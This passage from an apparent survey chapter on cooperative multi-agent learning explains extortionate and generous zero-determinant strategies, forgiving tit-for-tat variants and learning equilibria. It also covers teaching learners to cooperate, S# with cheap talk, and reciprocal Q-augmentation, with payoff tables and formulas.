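An agent can meet all three standards and still extort its partner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found simple strategies that do this.

These strategies depend only on the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. If the agent has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 1/2, the expected change in its cooperation from one round to the next is −1/2. If it has just defected and will now cooperate with probability 1/4, the expected change is +1/4. Over a long game these changes average out to zero, because the agent's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever.

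Now suppose the agent picks its four probabilities so that the change after each outcome is a fixed weighted sum of the two payoffs in that round:

$$\text{change}=\alpha\,u_{\text{agent}}+\beta\,u_{\text{partner}}+\gamma.$$

Averaging both sides over the whole game gives

$$0=\alpha\,s_{\text{agent}}+\beta\,s_{\text{partner}}+\gamma,$$

where $s$ is a player's average payoff. The partner influences which outcomes occur, but the equation holds whatever it does. The agent has imposed a linear relation on the two averages by itself. Press and Dyson reached this result by making a determinant equal zero, so they called such strategies *zero-determinant* strategies.

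An agent can fix its partner's average score. For example, it might cooperate with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after only its partner defected, 1/2 after only it defected, and 1/4 after mutual defection. Its partner then averages exactly 2 points a round, however the partner plays. An agent can't fix its own average this way.

An extortioner instead demands a multiple of whatever its partner gains over mutual defection. With a factor of three, the relation is

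$$s_{\text{agent}}-1=3\,(s_{\text{partner}}-1).$$

To impose it, the agent takes its own payoff minus 1, subtracts three times its partner's payoff minus 1, and divides by 26 so that the resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1:

| Last round | Agent's payoff − 1 | Partner's payoff − 1 | First minus three times second | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
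| Only the partner defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the agent defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, this agent cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Its average payoff per round is 41/11 (about 3.73), and its partner's is 21/11 (about 1.91). A partner that always defects gets 1 per round, and no strategy earns the partner more than always cooperating. A longer memory doesn't help the partner, because Press and Dyson proved that against an agent with a one-round memory, any longer-memory strategy gives the same results as some one-round strategy.

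A partner that simply adjusts its play to earn more therefore ends up being extorted. In simulations with an extortion factor of five, Press and Dyson let the partner improve its own score in small steps. Every run ended with the extortioner scoring its maximum of 3.94 and the partner scoring 1.59.

The partner can refuse by defecting. With an extortion factor of three, the partner then loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73, so an extortioner that notices may lower its demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy, refusing will not change its demand.

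### Generosity and the population it needs

Two extortioners who meet each impose the relation on the other, and the only pair of averages that satisfies both relations is 1 and 1. *Generous* strategies reverse the arrangement. They measure from the payoff for mutual cooperation, and if cooperation breaks down, the generous player loses more than its partner does. For example, an agent that cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.4, 0.65 and 0.1 after the four outcomes, in the same order, imposes

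$$3-s_{\text{agent}}=1.5\,(3-s_{\text{partner}}).$$

Over a long game, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Averages against a constant defector (agent, partner) | Security | Parity | Deterrence | Average with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
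| Generosity, factor 1.5 | 0.86, 1.57 | No | No | Yes | 3 |

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies take over in evolving populations, even though they look the most exploitable. They simulated 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategies were earning more, with occasional random mutations. Populations that began with extortionate strategies moved to generous ones. When mutations could produce any strategy with a one-round memory, the population spent more than a hundred times as long near the most stable generous strategies as chance would predict. But generosity has a limit. In a large population, selection can't displace a generous zero-determinant strategy as long as its loss is no more than about twice its partner's.

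Extortioners fail in such populations because their success produces more extortioners, who then earn 1 a round from each other. Very small populations are an exception. When there are only two players, they compete only with each other, so outscoring the other matters more than earning a lot. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) describes another exception: if the players come from two separate populations, extortion can prevail in the one that evolves more slowly, because the faster one adapts to the slower one's demands.

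An agent with a fixed strategy among partners who adapt resembles that slower population, and an experiment with people gave a similar result. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half of them earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. People eventually cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones, plausibly because it makes little sense to hold out against a program that won't change its strategy. The results on generosity are therefore a good guide to which strategies will spread by imitation, but a designer who cares only about one agent's earnings could still be tempted to use extortion.

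### How much to forgive

So far the players have made no mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting, with an average payoff of 2.5 each per round. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. When accidents are rare, each player's long-run average is 2.25 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

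A simple remedy is to forgive a defection with some probability $q$. A partner that always defects then averages $1+4q$. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 when it defects and 3 with probability $q$ when it cooperates, for an average of $(5+3q)/2$. Neither average exceeds 3 if $q$ is at most 1/3. The alternating partner sets this limit, since the constant defector alone would allow $q$ up to 1/2.

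Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out how much an agent can forgive if it remembers its partner's last $n$ moves. Their main results are for a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives its partner $b$. Suppose the agent reacts only to the number of defections it remembers. To deter cheating, its probability of cooperating after $k$ defections must be at most

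$$1-\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{b}.$$

With $b=3$, $c=1$ and a memory of three rounds, the agent always cooperates after no defections, and with probability at most 8/9 after one, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. It can be very forgiving, but it can't ignore a single defection. Tit-for-two-tats does ignore single defections, because it retaliates only after two in a row. A partner that defects every other round is therefore never punished, and with the payoffs used here it averages 4 while the agent averages 1.5.

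Glynatsi and colleagues extended Press and Dyson's result on memory to show that testing an agent against a few strategies is enough to check whether it can be exploited. If the agent reacts only to its partner's last $n$ moves, the partner has a deterministic best response that depends only on the partner's own last $n$ moves. For $n=2$, that leaves 16 strategies to test. In their simulations, evolution strongly favoured strategies that pass this test. Longer memories raised the rate of cooperation only for strategies that depended on the order of the partner's moves as well as their number.

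Guaranteeing parity at the same time is much harder when players make mistakes. The agent has to forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one, although the two look the same. Murase and Baek searched all deterministic strategies with memories of up to three rounds for ones that restore cooperation after rare errors but never let a partner get ahead in the long run. They found none with a memory of one round and 8 among the 65,536 with a memory of two. They found about 7 trillion with a memory of three, which is still fewer than one in two million of the strategies of that length.

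CAPRI, the strategy Murase and Baek recommend, has five rules. It cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts punishment after defecting by mistake, punishes a partner's lapse with a single defection, takes any chance to leave mutual defection, and defects in all other situations. A partner that defects by accident can show this by cooperating while CAPRI punishes it. An unconditional cooperator does badly against CAPRI. If CAPRI defects by accident, it then cooperates once, which gives the partner a chance to punish it. If the partner doesn't, the fifth rule applies and CAPRI keeps defecting. Murase and Baek intend this, because it keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading and letting defectors in.

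### Conditional cooperation without a "cooperate" button

All these strategies depend on knowing whether the partner cooperated, but a single step in the Coin Game doesn't reveal this. A partner may also have several equally harmless routes to its own coin. In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed these problems with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which measures how much a partner stands to gain from each action.

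Before deployment, the method trains two pairs of policies through self-play. In one run each agent receives its own reward, and in the other each receives the sum of both rewards. In the Coin Game, the selfish agents learned to grab every coin, while the others learned to take only their own colour. The agent keeps both results, as its defecting policy and its cooperative policy. It then plays a single game with an unknown partner, and at every step it does the following:

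1. It compares the partner's action with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place.
2. If they differ, it simulates many short continuations of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on.
3. The difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves is the partner's *debit* for that step. The agent adds it to a running total.
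4. While the total stays below a threshold, the agent plays its cooperative policy.
5. When the total crosses the threshold, the agent works out how many steps of mutual defection would cost the partner more than $\alpha$ times the debit, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. It defects for that many steps, clears the total and cooperates again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 2 points by cheating and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. With $\alpha=1.5$, the punishment must take away more than $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ points, so it lasts two rounds. In the Coin Game, a partner gains about 1 point by taking a coin of the wrong colour and loses half a point per coin while both players grab coins, so the punishment has to last for more than two coins on average. A partner that takes an unusual path to its own coin gains nothing by it and builds up no debit.

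Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, with exact calculations, even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates. The proof assumes that the partner would lose more from a lasting switch to defection than it could ever gain from one deviation, and that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the rewards in the same way. Unlike tit-for-tat, the agent returns to cooperation when the punishment period ends, even if its partner didn't cooperate during it.

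On the three measures defined earlier, for results with a copy, safety against a defector and the partner's incentive to cooperate, the agents scored as follows in the Coin Game:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger, judging by actions | 2 | 0 | −59 |

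The grim-trigger agent had the same two policies but defected forever as soon as its partner took an action that its cooperative policy would not have taken. Even two copies of it soon defected against each other because of harmless differences in their actions, and it scored almost the same as pure defection. The other agent did better because it measured its partner's gain.

Against a defector, approximate Markov tit-for-tat averaged −14 points, less than the 2 it would have earned by always defecting. The defector averaged 32 but would have earned 65 by cooperating. The pattern is the same as in tit-for-tat's 9-to-14 result, but the losses are larger because the agent needs time to notice the defection and keeps returning to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last to limit these losses.

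A defector trained in advance might not be the most dangerous partner, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze the agent and trained a new, selfish learner against it in the Coin Game. Learners trained against a pure cooperator learned to exploit it, and those trained against a defector also learned to take every coin. Learners trained against approximate Markov tit-for-tat learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. This test is more demanding than a match against fixed strategies, and researchers have since applied a similar exploiter test to language models. The evidence is still limited, since a learner may fail to find a weakness that exists. Lerer and Peysakhovich also could not repeat the test in their second game, a version of the video game Pong, because training was unstable.

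### Judging a partner by results

An agent using approximate Markov tit-for-tat must observe its partner's actions and simulate what would have happened otherwise. Peysakhovich and Lerer dropped both requirements in *consequentialist conditional cooperation*, which uses only the agent's own rewards. They kept the two trained policies and the three measures.

The agent cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above a threshold, and otherwise defects. The threshold lies between $\rho_{CC}$, its average reward when both cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$, its average when it cooperates with a defector:

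$$T=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. With $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is $0.9\times3+0.1\times0=2.7$. A constant defector pushes the agent's average below 2.7 at once and keeps it there, so the agent defects from then on. A partner that wants to make up can cooperate while the agent defects, which raises the agent's average. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

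The agent has two proven long-run guarantees. If the partner cooperates, both players average what they would under mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour leaves the agent below its threshold in the long run, the partner averages no more than it would under mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run averages don't depend on how the game starts, which rules out permanent damage from an early accident.

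The guarantees don't cover a partner that cheats little enough to keep the agent's average payoff above its threshold. In the example, a partner that defects in 9 rounds out of 100 leaves the agent with 2.73 and earns 3.18 itself. After 900 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could also defect nearly a hundred times in a row before the agent's average fell to 2.7. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves less room for such cheating, but makes the agent more likely to mistake ordinary bad luck for defection.

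Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method in Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so both agents do better if they leave the young fish for each other. To set the threshold, the agent simulated cooperative games and found the total reward that nine in ten of them exceeded. It then lowered that total slightly towards the average reward against a defector. The agent cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

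The method failed when a partner's actions had rare, large effects. In the Pong game, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the players do best by gently returning the ball forever. In a risky version the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, which comes to the same on average. The results over games of limited length were:

| Game and strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
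|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, consequentialist | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong, approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, consequentialist | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong the simpler method did slightly better on all three measures. In the risky version a defector could score several times before the agent lost anything, and IncentC turned negative, so partners earned more by defecting. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat reacted to the expected harm and still deterred defection, although it did less well when paired with copies of itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that a good agent would have to consider both actual losses and expected harm.

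### When the partner is still learning

Both methods finish training an agent before it meets a partner. If agents keep learning after deployment, an agent has to judge how its partner learns as well as the partner's current behaviour. Early on, even a partner that is willing to cooperate will make bad moves because it doesn't know the game.

The relevant standard is a *learning equilibrium*, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in the early 2000s. The players choose learning algorithms that deter deviation, so none of them can earn more in the long run by switching to a different algorithm. Convergence in self-play is not enough to meet this standard, since a player may still gain by switching.

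Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, built an algorithm that meets it in symmetric games, where no player has an advantage. Each agent learns, while playing, what a player earns on average by cooperating ($V^c$), by defecting on cooperators ($V^d$), and when the others do all they can to hold its reward down ($V^r$). One defection followed by $K$ punishments should earn no more than steady cooperation:

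$$\frac{V^d+K\,V^r}{K+1}\le V^c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K\ge\frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives $K=(5-3)/(3-1)=1$, so one round of punishment leaves a cheater with an average of $(5+1)/2=3$, the same as from cooperating. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one round of punishment to the minimum made the agent noticeably more robust. Where the highest total requires an unequal split, their agents take turns in the better position. In one variant, a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator loses 3, so agents that take turns average 3.5 each.

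In four matrix games and four grid games, neither of two standard selfish learners ever earned more against the algorithm than a second copy of the algorithm did. In a three-player game about sharing a cake, one of the selfish learners learned to share with two agents that used the algorithm. These results depend on favorable conditions. The agents see each other's actions and rewards, and they tell each other in advance when they will try random moves, so that none of them mistakes a random move for cheating. The theorem also assumes that only one player deviates at a time.

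In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft from 2020, Clifton and Riché considered agents whose deployers agree on a measure of welfare and a class of algorithms for maximising it. Each agent can then punish a partner that isn't using such an algorithm. They proved that, under technical conditions, this produces a learning equilibrium if every agent can verify whether its partner's behaviour fits the agreed algorithm. Punishments are temporary but last long enough for the agent to learn how to punish effectively.

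An agent that cannot observe how its partner is learning has to infer it. Clifton and Riché developed *learning tit-for-tat* for this purpose in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. The agent keeps two models of its partner. In the first, the partner is learning to maximise the sum of both rewards, and the agent estimates only how much the partner experiments. The second can fit any behaviour. After each episode of 20 steps, the agent compares how well the two models predict the partner's recent actions across many random resamples of the data. In the strictest setting, it concludes that the partner is defecting if the second model predicts better in 95 percent of the resamples. For one episode, it then plays a policy trained to minimise the partner's reward.

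An opponent can cheat on a test like this up to the limit of what the test can detect. Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that runs the same test on itself and acts selfishly only when it expects to pass. Over long games in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, the exploiter eventually cooperated. Over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it still gained a little. The payoffs were −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When both sides used their best mix of strategies, the learning tit-for-tat player got −1.23 and the player free to use an exploiter got −1.08.

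Learning tit-for-tat avoided exploitation by an ordinary selfish learner, but both players earned little. In the earlier draft's Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled into mutual defection. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game experiment, by contrast, the selfish learner came to cooperate. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that their agent was fixed and responded consistently to defection from the start, while learning tit-for-tat was still learning how to cooperate and how to punish.

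Clifton and Riché say their most restrictive assumption is that the agents know each other's rewards. An agent that could misreport its rewards might shift the agreed policy in its own favour without breaking the agreement. They also leave open which measure of welfare to use, and different measures can divide the gains differently.

Later work has kept the standard but shown that it is hard to meet. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) also observes that players often have strong incentives to abandon algorithms that converge in self-play, and it notes that for some classes of games no algorithm may be in equilibrium with itself. Jacq and colleagues had already pointed to asymmetric games of this kind, in which players compete for shared resources. Larger groups add to the difficulty because a single player has very little control over the others, as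 *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* observes. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning to punish one free-rider also deprives everyone who was cooperating of apples.

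## Can an agent teach its partner to cooperate, and should it be teachable itself?

A strategy can make cooperation the choice that earns its partner the most reward and still fail to produce cooperation, because the partner may never discover that cooperating is better. A partner that learns by trial and error has to try cooperating, receive a reward for it, and connect the reward to having cooperated.

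*Teaching* means acting so that a partner who learns from its own payoffs comes to cooperate. An agent is *teachable* if it can change its behaviour in response to what a partner rewards, punishes or says. An agent can have either ability without the other. Tit-for-tat can teach, but it never revises its own rule. A *naive learner*, which improves its own payoff while treating its partners as a fixed part of the environment, may be easy to teach but doesn't try to teach. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues count both abilities as part of cooperative intelligence in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They also point out that nobody can judge a teacher until its student has learned, so feedback may arrive long after the lesson.

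### How to measure teaching

Teaching and following seem to have no standard formal definitions. Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, found no clear ones, partly because the two overlap. For example, tit-for-tat reacts to its partner's moves like a follower, while a reinforcement learner with a low learning rate resembles a teacher because it sticks to one behaviour for a long time.

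Their own definition covers agents that first try to teach and switch to following if that fails. Such an agent is "self-teachable" if its teaching strategy and its following strategy each earn close to a best-response payoff against the other. The definition doesn't mention cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent would satisfy the definition if it always defected when teaching and played a best response to its partner's past moves when following, and two copies of this agent would defect forever.

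Researchers usually test how well an agent teaches cooperation by training a learner against it, then recording how often the learner cooperates and what it earns, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. A low score could mean that the agent teaches badly or that the learner is unable to learn to cooperate. Measuring the learner's teachability separately would require knowing what the best possible teacher could achieve with it.

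### A teacher and a student

In 1996, Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out how to calculate this. Their teacher knows the game and sees both players' moves. The student sees its own payoffs but doesn't know the rules that produce them. Each has two actions, and the teacher wants the student to settle on one of them. The student's payoffs determine how hard this is:

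- If the desired action always pays the student more, the student will learn it without help.
- If it pays more against only one of the teacher's actions, the teacher can simply keep playing that action.
- If even the lowest payoff from the other action is higher than the best payoff from the desired one, teaching is impossible.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more against either action, but the student prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The teacher can't succeed by repeating one action, so its moves have to depend on what the student does.

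Knobbout and Vreeswijk add a game in which the partner gets the same payoff whatever happens, so a teacher cannot reward or punish it.

If the teacher knows the student's learning rule, it can keep track of the student's internal estimates. Choosing how to teach then becomes a planning problem for a single agent. The value of a teaching policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{val}(\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k p_k,$$

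where $p_k$ is the probability that the student cooperates in round $k$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives earlier rounds more weight. The highest value that any policy can reach is a property of the learning rule alone. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe it as the degree of influence any agent can have over the student, which makes it close to a formal measure of teachability. But it counts only the student's cooperation. A student that keeps cooperating while its teacher exploits it scores as high as one that cooperates only with cooperators.

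They tested two kinds of student in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The simpler student remembered only a running estimate of the reward from each action. When it mostly followed these estimates rather than acting at random, a nearly optimal teacher got it to cooperate almost all the time. Tit-for-tat did badly with this student. Defection brought a high reward at once, and by the time tit-for-tat retaliated, the student might have switched to cooperating, in which case the punishment lowered its estimate for cooperation instead.

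The other student remembered the last pair of moves and took future rewards into account. As long as this student kept experimenting, tit-for-tat taught it to cooperate close to 100 percent of the time. If the student experimented less over time, as learning algorithms usually do, tit-for-tat was a less effective teacher than a second learner of the same kind. Computing the optimal teaching policy for this student was infeasible because it would have required about $10^{18}$ states. The same calculation for the simpler student covered about 40,000 states and took 12 hours on a workstation of the time.

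A rough estimate shows when tit-for-tat should succeed. Suppose the student has so far cooperated half the time at random, so tit-for-tat is also equally likely to cooperate or defect in the current round. If the student cooperates now, it expects $(3+0)/2$ in this round, and tit-for-tat will cooperate in the next, which is worth $(3+5)/2$. If the student defects, it expects $(5+1)/2$ now and $(0+1)/2$ next. With a discount factor $\gamma$ for the next round, cooperating is better when

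$$1.5+4\gamma>3+0.5\gamma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma>\tfrac{3}{7}.$$

Brafman and Tennenholtz tested this kind of estimate on many payoff tables. When it favoured defection, students nearly always ended up cooperating less than 20 percent of the time, and when it strongly favoured cooperation, most cooperated more than 65 percent of the time. When it favoured cooperation only weakly, it was a poor predictor of how often students cooperated.

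### Leaders and followers

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, looked for teaching strategies that work in many games and don't require a model of the partner's learning rule. They call an agent that simply adapts to its partner a follower, and they proposed two strategies for leading one:

- *Bully* always plays the action that earns it the most if the partner responds with its own best action.
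- *Godfather* picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. It plays its half, and whenever the partner fails to play the other half, it responds by holding the partner to its security level in the next round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is tit-for-tat.

They paired both with learners that remembered either nothing or their own last move. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they used a form of Stag Hunt (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 2 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0) and a version of Chicken (3 each for yielding, 1 each for daring, and 3.5 for a lone darer whose partner gets 1.5). The strategies earned these averages:

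| Strategy | Learner's memory | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | None | 1.20 | 2.85 | 3.38 |
| Bully | Last move | 1.20 | 2.85 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | None | 1.38 | 1.39 | 2.85 |
| Godfather | Last move | 2.95 | 2.81 | 2.95 |
| Copy of the learner | None | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.45 |
| Copy of the learner | Last move | 1.20 | 1.66 | 2.87 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only pairing that reached steady cooperation was Godfather with a learner that had a memory, and a memory of one move was enough. A learner that can't remember its last move can't connect it with the reward or punishment that follows.

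### What teaching costs

A threat works only if the partner understands it and expects the agent to carry it out. A naive learner can form that expectation only from the rewards it has received, so the agent's responses have to follow a pattern. An agent that cooperates at random in half the rounds is as generous as one that rewards cooperation and punishes defection equally often, but it teaches its partner to defect, because the partner averages 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting.

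The teacher also has to accept some losses. Suppose a learner that usually defects tries cooperating once against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round, when the learner has gone back to defecting. The learner earns 0 and then 5 over the two rounds, compared with 2 for defecting in both. The teacher loses 1 point by cooperating in the second round, because it gets 0 instead of 1. Over a hundred such lessons, it loses 100 points. If the learner then cooperates steadily, the teacher earns 3 a round instead of 1 and recovers its losses in 50 rounds. If the partner can't learn, the teacher never recovers them. The averages in the table leave out these early losses because Littman and Stone counted only the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds.

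A partner that already knows the agent's strategy doesn't need to be taught. Brafman and Tennenholtz also studied a population in which some agents follow a cooperative rule unconditionally and others punish anyone who breaks it. In their example, a newcomer that defects gains 8 points against each unconditional cooperator and loses 7 against each punisher. If there are more than eight punishers for every seven unconditional cooperators, a newcomer that knows this will cooperate from the start, so the punishers never have to punish it.

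### When the lesson benefits only the teacher

Economists call influencing a learner for one's own benefit *strategic teaching*. In Shoham and colleagues' game with the actions Up and Down, a patient row player could raise both players' payoffs by teaching. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives a game in which teaching harms the learner:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
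| **Up** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Down** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Up earns the row player more than Down whatever the column player does. The column player's best response to Up is Right, so the equilibrium gives each player 13. If the row player keeps choosing Down, a column player that learns will switch to Left. The row player then gets 15 and the learner gets 7. The learner doesn't know the row player's payoffs, so it can't tell whether the row player is misleading it or Down really is the row player's better action.

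Some learning rules use only a player's own payoffs and the moves it observes. Schipper proved that if such a rule leads to equilibrium in every game that has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, a player facing it can do better by teaching than by adopting the same rule. Averaged over all these games, a teacher can earn at least the *Stackelberg leader payoff*, which is what a player gets by committing to one action and letting its partner play a best response. This payoff is 15 in the game above but only 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the partner will defect against either action. To teach cooperation there, an agent has to commit to a rule like tit-for-tat.

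Some people do teach strategically. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000) found in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* that a model that allows for teaching describes and predicts behaviour better than one in which everybody only adapts. In an experiment Schipper describes, people competed in a simulated market against a program that always played a best response to their last move. One participant found a four-round cycle that earned more than the Stackelberg leader payoff. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) report a more benign effect in *Convergence*, where teachers seemed to help pairs reach equilibrium. But Schipper notes that the equilibrium in those games was also the outcome a selfish teacher would want.

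Whether an agent should be teachable therefore depends on who teaches it. Learning from the partner raised both players' earnings with Godfather in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but left the learner with only about 1.5, its security level, with Bully in Chicken. Littman and Stone suggest that an agent may sometimes gain by convincing a leader that it is too simple to be worth threatening. They also describe how a teacher that knew a learner's update rule in detail might train it to cooperate, exploit it for a few rounds, and then resume cooperating before the learner stopped.

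But as Stone pointed out, two agents that only teach can interfere with each other. A more promising design is an agent that can follow its partner's lead but checks whether doing so benefits it.

### An algorithm that talks with its partner

The algorithm S# (2018) works this way, and its designers tested it with people. They required it to perform well in many different games (generality), with partners it knew nothing about beforehand (flexibility), and within a few rounds, because people won't play thousands (learning speed). Flexibility included deterring partners that try to exploit the agent and winning over those that don't trust it.

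The designers first compared 25 existing algorithms across two-player games in which each player has two actions, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They used six measures, including average payoff across all partners, the worst result relative to other algorithms, and survival in an evolving population. Generalized tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games, and algorithms that minimize regret did poorly. Only S++ was among the best on every measure at every match length.

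S++ chooses among 13 strategies, which its designers call experts. It first calculates several compromises that the players could settle on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these include mutual cooperation, each of the one-sided outcomes, and taking turns between them. For each of five compromises, one expert simply plays its part, while another also punishes a partner that deviates until the deviation has become unprofitable. The remaining experts include one that protects the security level and one that learns a best response. S++ then repeats four steps:

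1. It compares each expert's potential payoff with an aspiration level, the payoff that currently counts as good enough.
2. It sets aside the experts that fall short.
3. It follows one of the others for several rounds.
4. It moves the aspiration level towards the average payoff it has just earned.

Because S++ accepts a good enough payoff, it rarely abandons cooperation once both players have established it. But in four repeated games, S++ and its human partners cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. People playing each other didn't cooperate consistently either.

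S# adds *cheap talk*, which means non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Before each round, both players can send messages from a fixed list. S# bases its messages on the expert it is following, so it can propose a plan, warn that it will punish deviations, complain, or say that it has forgiven its partner. If the partner proposes a plan that could meet the aspiration level, S# gives priority to experts that fit the plan. A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so the more often a partner breaks its own proposals, the less weight S# gives them. If the partner keeps ignoring S#'s proposals, S# stops sending messages.

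The designers ran three experiments with 220 participants, who played 472 repeated games in all. In the last experiment, people played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between people and S# and between pairs of people, so the benefit didn't depend on S#. Pairs of S# cooperated more than either of these pairings, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as people did with messages. Many people defected after a run of mutual cooperation, which almost always lowered their own earnings, and a sizable share broke promises. The designers calculated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their promises and not defected after mutual cooperation.

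These results come from five two-player games in which both players knew all the payoffs. S# also inherits S++'s tendency to exploit weak partners. Against an unconditional cooperator, for example, the expert that learns a best response soon defects all the time.

### Teaching with only one's own rewards

S# needs both players' payoffs to calculate its compromises. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that sees the state of the game and both players' actions, but only its own rewards. It estimates its partner's interests from what its own would be in the partner's place.

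The agent learns a value function $Q(s,a,b)$, which estimates its own long-run reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while its partner takes action $b$. It also learns to predict the partner's response, $\hat b(a)$, to each action it might take. It then adds a term in which the players have swapped places:

$$Q^C(s,a,b)=Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\,Q(s,\hat b(a),a).$$

The added term is what the agent would earn if it made the partner's predicted move and the partner made the agent's. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. Maximizing $Q^C$ gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting the term instead of adding it gives a defecting policy. For a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with $\alpha=1$ and correct predictions, the values are:

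| Agent's move | Partner's move | Own payoff | Payoff with places swapped | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Whichever move the partner makes, cooperating gives a higher sum of the two players' payoffs, while defecting gives a higher difference between the agent's payoff and its partner's. This approach works only if the partner's interests resemble the agent's own. Morri and colleagues say that the players need the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes, but not the same payoffs. In one test, two copies of the agent still learned to cooperate when one received 7 for mutual cooperation and the other received 3.

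To decide when to punish, the agent keeps a running total $G_t$:

$$G_t=\max\{0,\;G_{t-1}+\delta_t\}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the value the agent would expect if its partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value it expects given what the partner actually did. When $G_t$ passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets $G_t$ to zero and cooperates again.

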